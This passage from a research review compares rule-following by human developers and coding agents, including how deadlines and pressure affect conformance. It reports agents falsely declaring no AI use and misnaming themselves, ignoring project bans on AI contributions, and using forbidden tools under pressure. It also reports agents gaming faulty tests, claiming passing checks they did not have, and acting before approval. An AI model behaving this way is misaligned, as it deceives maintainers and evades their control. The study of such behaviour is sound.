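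Faulty scripts could also produce such a split. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and judged that 67 (71.3%) implemented their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was treating an example as the rule. If a context file illustrates a naming convention with one function name, the script may require that exact name and fail every commit. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62% of the accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to them. The researchers filtered out such commits by file type, but the filter misses some. A script with either fault tends to return the same result every time, so it adds to the "always" or "never" group. The researchers could not tell which error had more effect on the average.

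Compliance also varied by subject:

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

The gap between testing and implementation details remained significant when the researchers dropped instructions with few commits. Development process, which includes rules on commits and branches, had a low figure, but its differences from other categories were no longer significant. Only 14 of its 50 instructions had three or more commits.

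The study provides little evidence about process rules in general, because many of them, such as running the linter, leave no trace in the submitted files and were excluded in the first step. Implementation details, testing and documentation account for four-fifths of the instructions checked, so the 59.8% mostly measures how well agents' files match a project's conventions. Some of that match must come from habit, as with the Java projects, but the researchers could not see what the agents would have done without the instructions. They also did not run the scripts on people's commits in the same repositories, which would have provided a human baseline with the same measurement errors.

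### The same import rules for people and agents

The closest thing to a direct comparison covers a narrow set of rules, those restricting what one part of a program may import, meaning which other parts or libraries it may use. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 184 of these rules from context files. A language model put each rule into a checkable form, one of the researchers reviewed all of them, and an ordinary program then read the import lines in the code.

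After these rules were in place, developers and agents made 7,480 commits to files that the rules cover. Five of the 1,728 commits with a visible trace of an agent broke a rule (0.29%), compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). When Ghimire and Damian compared commits within the same project, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agents, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2. They estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits. Agents made two of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports, fewer than their proportional share of about seven.

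The rates count every commit that changed a covered file, even when its author had no reason to import anything, so they don't show that either group follows the rules 99.7% of the time when they apply. The two groups also learned of the rules differently, since an agent's harness loads the context file and a human colleague may never have opened it. Some of the "other" commits are probably unmarked agent work.

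The teams themselves had a worse record than either group of commits. Existing code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those 33 remained broken. One project banned a library from its business code while that code imported it in 107 places. For 26 of the 33 rules, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Several of these rules describe a migration the team hoped to finish, but most files include no note that it is incomplete.

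This affects how to interpret the instructions that agents "never" followed in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*. The study's scripts checked the whole of each changed file, not just the lines the agent had changed. If a file already broke a rule, the agent would fail the check even if its own lines followed the rule.

### Added-step and restraint rules in a controlled test

A controlled test avoids the problem of old code, because researchers can see what the agent did from beginning to end. In RepoComplianceBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from 106 issues, each agent had to fix a bug, commit the fix and write a pull request description. Each run tested one of four rules:

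- **Disclose:** state that AI helped with the change, and name the AI truthfully.
- **Verify:** run the required checks before submitting.
- **Refuse:** contribute nothing, because the project bans AI contributions.
- **Handoff:** leave a particular step, such as opening the pull request, to a human.

Rules that require disclosing or verifying are added-step rules, while rules that require refusing or handing off are restraint rules. Both kinds are common in open source. For example, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 48.8% of popular projects' AI policies require contributors to disclose AI use.

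Projects disagree about whether commit messages should credit the AI, so an agent has to check each project's rules rather than follow one fixed habit. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of context files, found that among projects with rules on commit messages, 3.5% require such a credit and 7.4% forbid it.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The table compares unaided runs with runs where the context file contained a reminder or a quotation of the rule. The last column counts only the runs that broke the rule unaided and then got a corrective message:

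| Rule and model | Unaided | Reminder | Quotation | Complied after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclose** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% | 17 of 23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% | 11 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% | 18 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% | 18 of 19 |
| **Verify** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 48% | 46% | 13 of 14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 8% | 27 of 27 |
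| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 84% | 92% | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 46% | 42% | 16 of 19 |
| **Refuse** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 of 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7 of 30 |

No agent handed off a step unaided. After correction, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, in three of nine runs. With nine or ten runs per agent, the handoff results are rough, and the researchers could not estimate the effect of a reminder or quotation.

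Yang and colleagues conclude that quoting the rule where the agent reads it, reminding the agent of it, or giving one round of feedback raises compliance with added-step rules to 77–100%. Their results support this for feedback, with one exception, but not for reminders and hardly for quoting the rule. Quoting the rule greatly increased disclosure for three of the four agents but did not change verification. GPT-5.5 ran the checks about nine times in ten with or without the rule, and GPT-5.3-Codex almost never ran them, even with the rule in its context file. These look like habits rather than responses to a rule, but they are easy to override. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks every time after a message pointed out that it had skipped them.

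The exception is GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosures, which reached only 55% compliance even counting the runs that had complied unaided. The model often named the wrong company, signing its work as Claude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake. Some agents ticked a box declaring that they had used no AI. A project that checks only whether a disclosure is present would accept the false signatures.

Restraint rules had almost no effect under any condition. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs where it was told that the project bans AI work and asked to withdraw. With about 30 runs per agent, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, so it is safer to say that agents rarely refuse than that they never do.

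Judging by the import rules, prohibition alone doesn't seem to be the problem for agents. An agent that may not import one library can usually finish the job another way, but an agent in a project that bans AI contributions can't finish the job without breaking the rule. Yang and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for completing tasks and never for stopping. The test also put the project's rule in conflict with the user's request for a fix. An agent might reasonably give the user priority, though the project would still count the result as a violation.

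This rule has no human baseline, because a ban on AI contributions doesn't apply to people. The nearest human equivalent may be the direct commits that Elazhary and colleagues counted. A maintainer who can push straight to the main branch has to hold back and wait for a colleague. Many apparently don't, though nobody knows how many of them were required to wait.

### Newer models

The companies behind these four models have since released newer ones, so the exact percentages are out of date. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested four other models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was released in July 2026. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 mandatory rules, each with a small program that checks the agent's commits and the record of its actions. The rules cover areas such as documentation, test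 style, commit messages and how agents run tests. Human annotators accepted 87.2% of a sample of these programs, so some of the recorded violations are probably errors.

Across 500 bug-fixing tasks, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, while fixing 75% to 94% of the bugs, depending on the model and harness. About half the violations happened before the agent packaged its final commit, for example when it ran tests the wrong way. A reviewer who sees only the finished change would miss most of these.

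The prompt told the agents where to find the project's policies and to look there before starting, but they searched for the policies in only 28.9% of runs. That is far above the 3.5% of runs in which Yang and colleagues saw unaided agents open the relevant file, but it is poor for an explicit instruction. When Dang and colleagues instead collected all the rules in one local file, compliance rose by 8.75% on average, but agents still broke more than a third of the applicable rules.

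### One rule in four wordings

How a team phrases a rule can matter as much as which model reads it. Tsuchida and colleagues added one rule to the end of the context file in 86 tasks from ten repositories. It required the comment "# @tracked" at the top of every Python function the agent added or changed. They wrote it in four ways and ran each version three times:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
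|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than both direct ones for every model whose results differed significantly. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a condition more easily because they must first judge whether it applies. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Claude Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Claude Opus 5. The study tested only one text per style, so another sentence in the same style might have done better or worse.

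Following any of these texts takes no judgement and little effort. Counted strictly by session, Claude Opus 5 still failed more than a fifth of the time with the best wording. The two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, mostly ignored the rule, which may be partly because they ran in a different harness from the Claude models.

Other features of a context file seem to matter less than developers assume. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a similar comment rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. None had a detectable effect on adherence. The evidence for no effect is good for length and contradiction but weaker for position and the number of files.

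Compliance fell as a session went on. The odds that the agent would add the comment dropped by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 90% would be at about 79% after 15 more functions. The actual decline was less even, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the results. Compliance also varied by task, with a gap of 26 points between two of the five tasks.

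An agent can also do well on each rule but badly overall because there are so many rules. In *OctoBench* (2026), Tsuchida and colleagues report that agents complied with individual rules 80% to 86% of the time. The benchmark has 7,098 checklist items for 217 tasks, or about 33 per task. An agent that met each item 85% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about one task in 200 without a violation.

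### Not finding a rule and breaking a known one

A violation can mean that the worker never found the rule or that the worker knew it and broke it anyway. For agents, the quotation runs in RepoComplianceBench make it possible to estimate how much each contributes. Let *f* be the share of runs in which the agent has the rule in front of it, *k* its compliance in those runs, and *h* its compliance from habit alone. Then:

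overall compliance = *f* × *k* + (1 − *f*) × *h*

Unaided agents opened the relevant policy file so rarely that *f* was close to zero, so their score is roughly *h*. When the rule was quoted in a file that the harness always loads, the score is roughly *k*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 37% of unaided runs and 77% of runs with the rule quoted. Of the 63 points separating its unaided score from full compliance, it lost 40 because it didn't find the rule and 23 even with the rule in its context. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 36 and 24 points.

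Agents' failure to find the other rules explains almost none of the violations of those rules. Quoting the verification rule raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 4% to 8%, a difference of one run. Three of the four agents never refused when a ban on AI contributions was quoted to them. Most of the unaided violations would evidently have happened even if the agent had read the policy, although Yang and colleagues report that it had never opened the policy in 242 of the 248.

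*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows known violations more directly, though outside programming. It gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacks a signature. Agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs on average when it was in an internal document, compared with 4.7% when the user stated it in the request. Six of the models broke the document's rule in at least half of their runs, and the other six did so in no more than 6.2%.

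Agents had usually seen these rules before breaking them. In runs where the harness also pressed the agent to finish, 98.3% of violations of a document's rule were by agents that had been shown the rule before they began using the work tools. In a sample of such cases, 89% of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before breaking it. Lee and colleagues think that agents give more weight to instructions from the user than to rules they come across while working. That would also help explain why, in RepoComplianceBench, quoting the verification rule in a context file had so little effect while a direct message worked. But the message also came after the mistake and named it, so its position in the conversation may not be the only reason it worked.

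People often have trouble finding the rules too, sometimes because nobody has written them down. Gaughan, Champion and colleagues (2025), in *The Introduction of README and CONTRIBUTING Files in Open Source Software Development*, studied more than 4,200 widely used open-source projects and found a CONTRIBUTING file in only about one in six. Projects often added the file after a surge of contributions, so those contributors had no such file to read. Even when the file exists, it may omit much of what a newcomer needs. Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026), in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, cite a finding that 52% of projects lack guidance on at least three of six basic topics, such as choosing a task or setting up the software.

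Elazhary and colleagues note that GitHub points people to the guidelines when they make a contribution, much like the reminder in RepoComplianceBench. An agent that works from the command line would probably never see GitHub's notice. But none of these studies recorded how many people open the file, so there is no human figure to compare with the 3.5% for agents.

The best evidence of people breaking a rule they know comes from the students in Hannover. One team conformed more after a reminder, and the agents likewise verified more after a corrective message. For working developers under a written project rule, *f* and *k* are both unknown. Researchers could estimate them by recording which files developers open and showing the rule to half of the developers before they start.

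## What deadlines and other pressure do to conformance

Developers under time pressure usually work faster and produce worse software. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found this pattern in most of the high-quality studies. But most of these studies recorded results rather than how people worked, and worse software doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule.

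Among the studies that measured outcomes, seven found that pressure made work more efficient, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it made work less efficient. Nine found lower quality under pressure, and three found higher quality. These counts consider only the direction of each result, so they include some that could easily be due to chance. Two of the nine lower-quality results, for example, have p-values of 0.34 and 0.4. The studies also measured quality in very different ways, including defects, client satisfaction, and where people looked on a screen.

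### Faster work and more defects

In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, which the review summarises, 130 students manually tested software for defects, some under a time limit. Those with the limit found fewer defects each but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than one unhurried tester for the same total effort. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that pressure lowers quality largely because people spend less time on the work, and this result fits that explanation.

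Mäntylä and others also rewarded students for finishing requirements reviews or test cases early. The hurried reviewers found fewer defects, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.34), and the test cases were about as good as those written without the reward (p = 0.92). Both hurried groups got more done per unit of time.

Nan and Harter studied 66 industrial projects. They defined schedule pressure as the gap between the estimated time and the time negotiated with the customer, divided by the estimate, so a project estimated at 100 days but promised in 80 has a pressure of 0.2. Projects under more schedule pressure took less time and probably less effort (p = 0.07). Budget pressure reduced time and effort up to a point, after which they rose again. Defects relative to project size rose with schedule pressure and fell with budget pressure, but these simple correlations didn't adjust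 for other differences between projects.

Cataldo studied more than 200 projects at a company with teams around the world and found that expected defects were 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. He measured time pressure by how unevenly a project completed its tasks from month to month, but that unevenness could have other causes.

None of these studies counted violations, and defect counts don't reliably indicate them. A tester given half the time can follow every rule and still find fewer defects, and a developer can skip a required test without introducing a defect.

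### The steps people drop

The evidence on conformance comes mainly from interviews and surveys. Developers interviewed by Rahmandad and Weiss described omitting code reviews, unit tests and documentation under pressure. Interviews by Cao and colleagues found that developers largely ignored refactoring and did less unit testing. In a survey with 226 respondents, time pressure was the most common obstacle to software reviews, cited by 75%. A study of 31 developers at four companies found that they avoided pair programming near a release. Cao's interviewees thought that working in pairs might prevent corner-cutting, so teams may abandon the practice when it would help most.

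However, when Nugroho and Chaudron asked why code departs from its design, respondents rated deadlines as the least important of the suggested causes, and 27% said deadlines never caused it.

These studies don't report conformance rates both with and without a deadline. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) still listed fewer test runs under pressure as a hypothesis for future research.

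Skipping any of the dropped steps saves time immediately, while any harm comes later and falls partly on somebody else, which suggests how pressure works. Suppose the leap-year fix is due in an hour and the developer can't finish everything. The fix itself has to stay, because its absence would be obvious at the deadline. A regression test takes twenty minutes and may be useful only next year, when somebody else edits the function, and the feature looks the same in the demonstration without it. If the developer skips the test and nothing breaks that month, the developer may conclude that it was unnecessary, and the manager may base the next estimate on the faster pace. Rahmandad and Weiss's simulation includes the delayed harm as extra maintenance.

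By this reasoning, the first steps dropped under pressure are those whose benefits come late and whose omission is hard to see. One of the student teams in Hannover fits this pattern. On its busiest day, it neglected partner switching but not test-first, which its teachers had recently checked. With seven students and one deadline, this could be a coincidence.

### Austin's model of shortcuts

In Robert Austin's 2001 agency model, which Kuutila and colleagues also cover, developers care about quality but choose to take shortcuts because they fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. An agency model describes a worker who knows things their manager can't see, in this case whether the work was done properly.

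In a simplified model, a developer whose task is running late takes the shortcut if the expected harm from missing the deadline (*M*) is greater than how much the developer minds lowering the quality (*Q*). *Q* includes the risk of being found out.

Adding slack to deadlines, the usual remedy, means fewer tasks run late, but when nearly everyone finishes on time, a late developer stands out, which raises *M* for the tasks that still overrun. If deadlines are so tight that most people miss them, being late is no longer embarrassing, and *M* can fall below *Q*, which leaves developers no reason to take shortcuts. Austin therefore recommends aggressive deadlines that people are allowed to miss, with separate estimates for planning.

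This only works if managers actually tolerate lateness. Verner and colleagues surveyed failed projects and found that overly aggressive delivery dates led teams to skip quality-assurance practices in six of the eight, presumably because missing those dates was not acceptable. Austin's model is theoretical, so it can't show how often managers could convince teams that lateness would be tolerated. But it separates having too little time from being punished for running out of it, which most studies combine.

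### What could count as pressure for an agent

A coding agent has no career to protect, so pressure must mean something different for it than for a human developer. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, define pressure as a feature of the agent's situation, and explicitly not as a psychological state. They list three sources: scarce resources, such as a limit on steps; obstacles, such as a tool that keeps failing; and social pressure, such as an urgent message from the user. A metric the agent is supposed to reach could also count as pressure.

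An agent told in its prompt that it has an hour may still be able to take as many steps as before, but a limit in the harness cuts the work short whether or not the model is told about it.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) tested coding agents under enforced time limits. The agents had to write tests, run them and repair the ones that didn't work. With 60 seconds, the average pass rate of their tests was 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python. With 600 seconds, it was 92.4% and 91.4%. The pass rate measures the quality of the tests, not conformance to a process, and much of the failure at 60 seconds came from agents running out of time. If a project required a passing test run before submission, a checking script would record many violations at the 60-second limit, even though agents that were cut off hadn't chosen to skip anything.

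### Rule-breaking with and without pressure

The experiments that count rule-breaking mostly apply pressure through text. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each agent had a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour.

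Lee and colleagues gave agents their office tasks, which could be finished only by breaking a rule, both with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to complete the work, a sentence telling the agent not to stop before finishing, and up to six automatic messages telling it to continue if it stopped early.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) has the experiments closest to a programming mandate. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so to comply they had to submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. Vaid then added a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, agents saw the work of six teammates who had submitted honest code and failed.

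Jiang and Tang tested five models under low and high pressure on travel planning, web tasks and other work outside programming. They measured the average share of rule checks that an agent passed, but the table shows the share it failed.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Rule-breaking without it | Rule-breaking with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 12 messages of increasing intensity | 18.6% of tasks | 46.9% of tasks |
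| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document | Push to finish | 32.2% of runs | 43.6% of runs |
| Lee and colleagues, rule stated by the user | Push to finish | 4.7% of runs | 8.5% of runs |
| Vaid | Sentence about what is accepted | 6% of agents | 44% of agents |
| Vaid | Six honest teammates who failed | 0% of agents | 14% of agents |
| Jiang and Tang | Urgency and a rule that blocks the goal | 46% of checks | 59% of checks |

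Every row shows an increase, but not all of the increases are due to pressure alone. In *PropensityBench*, the pressure runs also gave agents many more chances to break the rule. A run without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, while a full pressure run had 13 such rounds, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted as breaking the rule. GPT-4o used it in 4.7% of tasks without pressure and 46.1% with it. If its chance had stayed at 4.7% in each of 13 independent rounds, the total would have been 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 46.5%, even if pressure had no effect. For OpenAI's o3, the same calculation gives 25%, well above the measured 10.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%, about twice what repetition alone would produce.

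An agent that has refused once will probably refuse again, so the rounds aren't independent and this calculation overstates the effect of repetition. Some models used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message in more than 90% of their violations. That suggests the messages mattered, although every new round started with one. A control group that received 12 neutral messages would have shown whether the pressure had an effect beyond repetition.

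Lee and colleagues did include such a control, in which the harness sent agents only a neutral line each time they stopped. Violations did not differ significantly from the runs without a push in 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, so the instruction to continue seems to have raised the rate. Half of the extra violations came before the harness had sent any reminder, when only the opening instructions had told the agent to finish.

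The push had the largest effect on rules against bypassing restrictions, such as releasing software before its approval, where violations of a document's rule rose by 22 points. Data leaks rose by only 3 points, which could be chance. A judge model found that the agent's final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 of the 178 violations that occurred only under the push. The models were all openly available and ran in one harness, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial agents.

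Vaid's result is the largest, but it may not be an effect of pressure, because the added sentence contains no deadline, threat or appeal. Vaid suggests that agents take the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission, and some agents cited it as their reason. They could also be inferring from it which of two conflicting goals counts. The effect depends on the model too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

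Jiang and Tang increased the urgency and the conflict between rule and task together. One high-pressure task bans air travel but sets an arrival time that only a flight can meet. Some of the fall in compliance must therefore come from making the rule harder to keep. They describe one agent that faced the same conflict without the urgent wording and refused, but one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

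The effect of a performance target is even harder to assess. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 40 tasks with a target, such as inviting 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The benchmark had no version without a target, so nobody knows how many of those violations the target caused.

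Li and colleagues only mentioned the target in some prompts and ordered the agents to reach it in others. Averaged over the 12 models, agents broke the rules in 29% of runs with the mention and 34% with the order, though three models broke them slightly less often when given the order. The wording mattered much less than the choice of model. When later asked to judge their own violations, the models called 83% of them unethical.

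### Why similar results can have different causes

Deadlines seem to make developers put getting the result ahead of following the rules, and pressure seems to do the same to agents. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because the best human numbers are for defects and the agent numbers are for violations. Cataldo found 47% more defects, while Lee and colleagues found an 11-point rise in violations.

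The studies of people and agents also cover different kinds of rules. People under deadlines mostly drop added steps such as tests and documentation, while the agent experiments mostly test whether the agent will do something forbidden. Those experiments leave out most of what goes wrong in ordinary coding work. In *Harness-IF* (2026), which did not vary pressure, 77.1% of coding agents' rule failures were cases where the agent did less than a rule required. This was mainly because more rules required an action than prohibited one. Agents failed both kinds at about the same rate (23.8% for requirements and 20.8% for prohibitions).

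Researchers often expect an inverted U for people, with performance improving under moderate pressure and falling under too much, as in the budget results of Nan and Harter. The curves in *PropensityBench* rise with every level of pressure, but their shape can mislead because they are cumulative. An agent that has used the forbidden tool stays in the count, so the curves could not fall even if the strongest messages had made agents more careful.

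Even if both curves had the same shape, different things would probably relieve the pressure on developers and agents. A developer with an hour left lacks the time to write the test, and deleting the word "urgent" from the manager's email doesn't change that. Extra time seems to help people. At one large software company, teams with periods of unscheduled buffer time kept to their schedules better. For Vaid's agents, removing a sentence cut cheating from 44% to 6%, with no extra time.

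Social pressure seems to affect people and agents more similarly. Kuutila and colleagues (2017) cite a survey of auditors in which pressure from peers affected ethical behaviour more than pressure from managers. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But a person may copy colleagues to fit in, whereas the teammate's cheat also showed the agents a way to pass the test.

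Pressure could make agents more likely to follow some of the rules that people tend to drop and less likely to follow others. Pressure to finish raised the median number of tool calls in Lee and colleagues' runs from 22 to 41, so these agents did more work. An agent that keeps going might run tests it would otherwise have skipped, but it might also be more likely to release software without approval.

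## Whether the violations of people and agents are alike

People and agents can break a rule equally often and still cause a team different problems. If one developer skips tests before deadlines, a reviewer can check that developer's work more closely then, but this doesn't help with an agent that skips tests in every repository. This section compares the form, causes and distribution of violations, how honestly people and agents report them, and what happens after a correction. Few of these have been measured in both groups.

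### Forms of violation

Earlier sections contain examples of each form from both groups:

| Form | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Step omitted | Pairs of programmers skipped refactoring once the tests passed | GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 4% of unaided runs |
| Wrong order | Students in Hannover submitted about half of their new classes before or without a test | Devstral-small kept writing the test first when told to patch first |
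| Empty performance | Senior developers approved each other's changes immediately | The median test from one model had no assertions |
| Forbidden action | 9 of 5,752 commits broke an import rule | 5 of 1,728 commits broke an import rule |
| False report | Participants said they followed TDD but had written no tests | Agents ticked a box declaring that they had used no AI |

People and agents were subject to the same rules only in the study of import rules, which was too small to show which group broke them more often. The other rows show that both groups commit each form of violation, but they don't show whether the proportions are similar.

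Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closest to breaking down agents' violations by type. They used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, misreported its own work in 23%, and gone beyond the request in 10%. The categories overlap, and in 28% of the misreporting episodes the agent had also violated a constraint, such as when it reported meeting a condition that it hadn't met.

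These figures are shares of complaints, and developers probably complain more about an ignored instruction than about a small bug they can fix themselves. There is no matching breakdown of complaints about human colleagues.

### Skipped steps in AgentLens and ProjDevBench

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) reviewed whole sessions as well as the finished code, so they could see skipped and reordered steps. Their benchmark has 16 programming scenarios based on interviews with programmers about recent work and on anonymised usage data. Each scenario sets out a sequence of steps, some of which require the agent to wait for approval. A language model plays the user twice per scenario, once relaxed and once irritated, so each agent produces 32 trajectories.

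GPT-5.4 then scores every trajectory on five dimensions and explains each score in writing, citing the record. The instruction-compliance dimension measures whether the agent followed explicit rules and took the requested steps in the requested order, regardless of how good the result was. Separate programs check the result, for example by running the project's tests.

The full report that the researchers published is for one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its mean score for instruction compliance was 0.52 out of 1. The judge uses a coarse scale on which, at least for one of the other dimensions, 0.5 means "tolerable", so the score doesn't mean that the agent followed 52% of its instructions. The reviews found these problems, often several in one session:

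| Problem | Reviews that mention it, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Skipped or merged steps, acted before approval, or failed to stop | At least 15 |
| Used the wrong format for replies | At least 14 |
| Failed to verify the work as instructed | At least 10 |
| Left out required investigation or reporting | At least 9 |

The verification failures include claims that all checks had passed when some had failed or could not run. They also include narrower tests than the user requested, skipped analysis steps and too many retries, so 10 in 32 is not the rate of false claims. When the judge assessed how pleasant the same sessions were for the user, 16 of the 32 reviews mentioned inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported status claims, so the count evidently depends on what the judge is asked to look for.

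Compliance scores ranged from 33 to 75 out of 100 across 17 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and Kimi K2.6, which had trouble with its provider's handling of tool calls, scored lowest. Podivilov and colleagues have not published a test of the judge against human reviewers. No human developers worked through the scenarios, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.52.

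Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProjDevBench*, found a more basic omission. They asked six coding agents, running models from late 2025, to complete 20 software projects, many of them from scratch. In multiple cases, the agent committed its code locally but never pushed it to the remote repository, so the submission was incomplete. Some agents also gave the program the wrong name, used forbidden libraries or edited protected files. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents treat writing the code as the task and other requirements as secondary. They don't report how many violations occurred, so we can't calculate a violation rate.

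The programmers in Italy who stopped once their tests passed seem to have had a similar idea to the agents of when work is finished. The similarity is only plausible, because the programmers left out tidying while the agents left out delivery, and nobody has given both groups the same project.

### Causes

People can usually give a reason for breaking a rule, even if it isn't the real one. With agents, researchers have to infer the cause from the record or run an experiment.

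Ignorance of the rule is the explanation for agents' violations with the best experimental support, because three of the four models in RepoComplianceBench disclosed their involvement far more often when the context file quoted the rule. Ignorance is also plausible for people, since many projects have no written guidelines, but no experiment has tested it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues, which found that most human interventions on agents' pull requests gave guidance, such as enforcing or explaining a project's conventions. That also fits ignorance, although a reviewer would write much the same comment to an agent that had read the convention and ignored it.

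It is well documented that people skip required steps to save time and effort. For example, they skip reviews to avoid waiting days for approval of a tiny fix. GPT-5 mini tended to leave out the reproducing test on easy bugs, which looks similar, but nobody has shown that it did so to save effort. In experiments, agents break rules more often under pressure, and according to surveys and interviews, people do too.

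Disagreement is harder to identify in an agent than in a person. Tang and colleagues classify 2.4% of episodes as cases where an agent's default behaviour overrode an explicit constraint, for example by adding checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. A human developer who did this might well think the instruction was wrong, but the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show that it evaluated the instruction.

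Losing track of an earlier instruction accounts for another 4.3%, including cases where the agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. The true share could be higher, because 36% of episodes are labelled only as failures to follow a clear instruction, and the cause of another 27% could not be determined. Two human experts gave the same cause in only 65% of the cases they both labelled.

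### How violations are spread

How well people follow a process varies from person to person and, as in Hannover, from day to day. Agents' violations depend more on the rule and the model, as in the study where agents followed most instructions either always or never.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) contains a clear example of this. Dhuri gave four agents the same rules file for a set of small repositories, and two of the rules turned out to conflict. One required idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and the other required agents to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the second rule, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

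In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that it had finished and that every test passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its report was accurate about the tests it had written itself. The 11 steps came from four repositories, and Dhuri ran each combination only once, so it isn't clear how consistently the agent would interpret the rules this way. The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's view of which rule should take precedence, and a team that cared more about the keys would have blamed the other three agents. But four human developers in four repositories would probably not all have resolved the conflict the same way.

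Repeated runs of one model also tend to succeed or fail together. Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of their 32 combinations of scenario and user. It passed the automatic checks in 116 of the 160 runs, or 72.5%. If the runs had been independent, it would have passed all five in about 6 combinations (32 × 0.725⁵), but it did so in 15. The correlation between two runs of the same combination was about 0.36. The checks measure success at the task, not rule-following, and some of the correlation reflects differences in how hard the combinations were, which would affect people too.

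### Correlated failure

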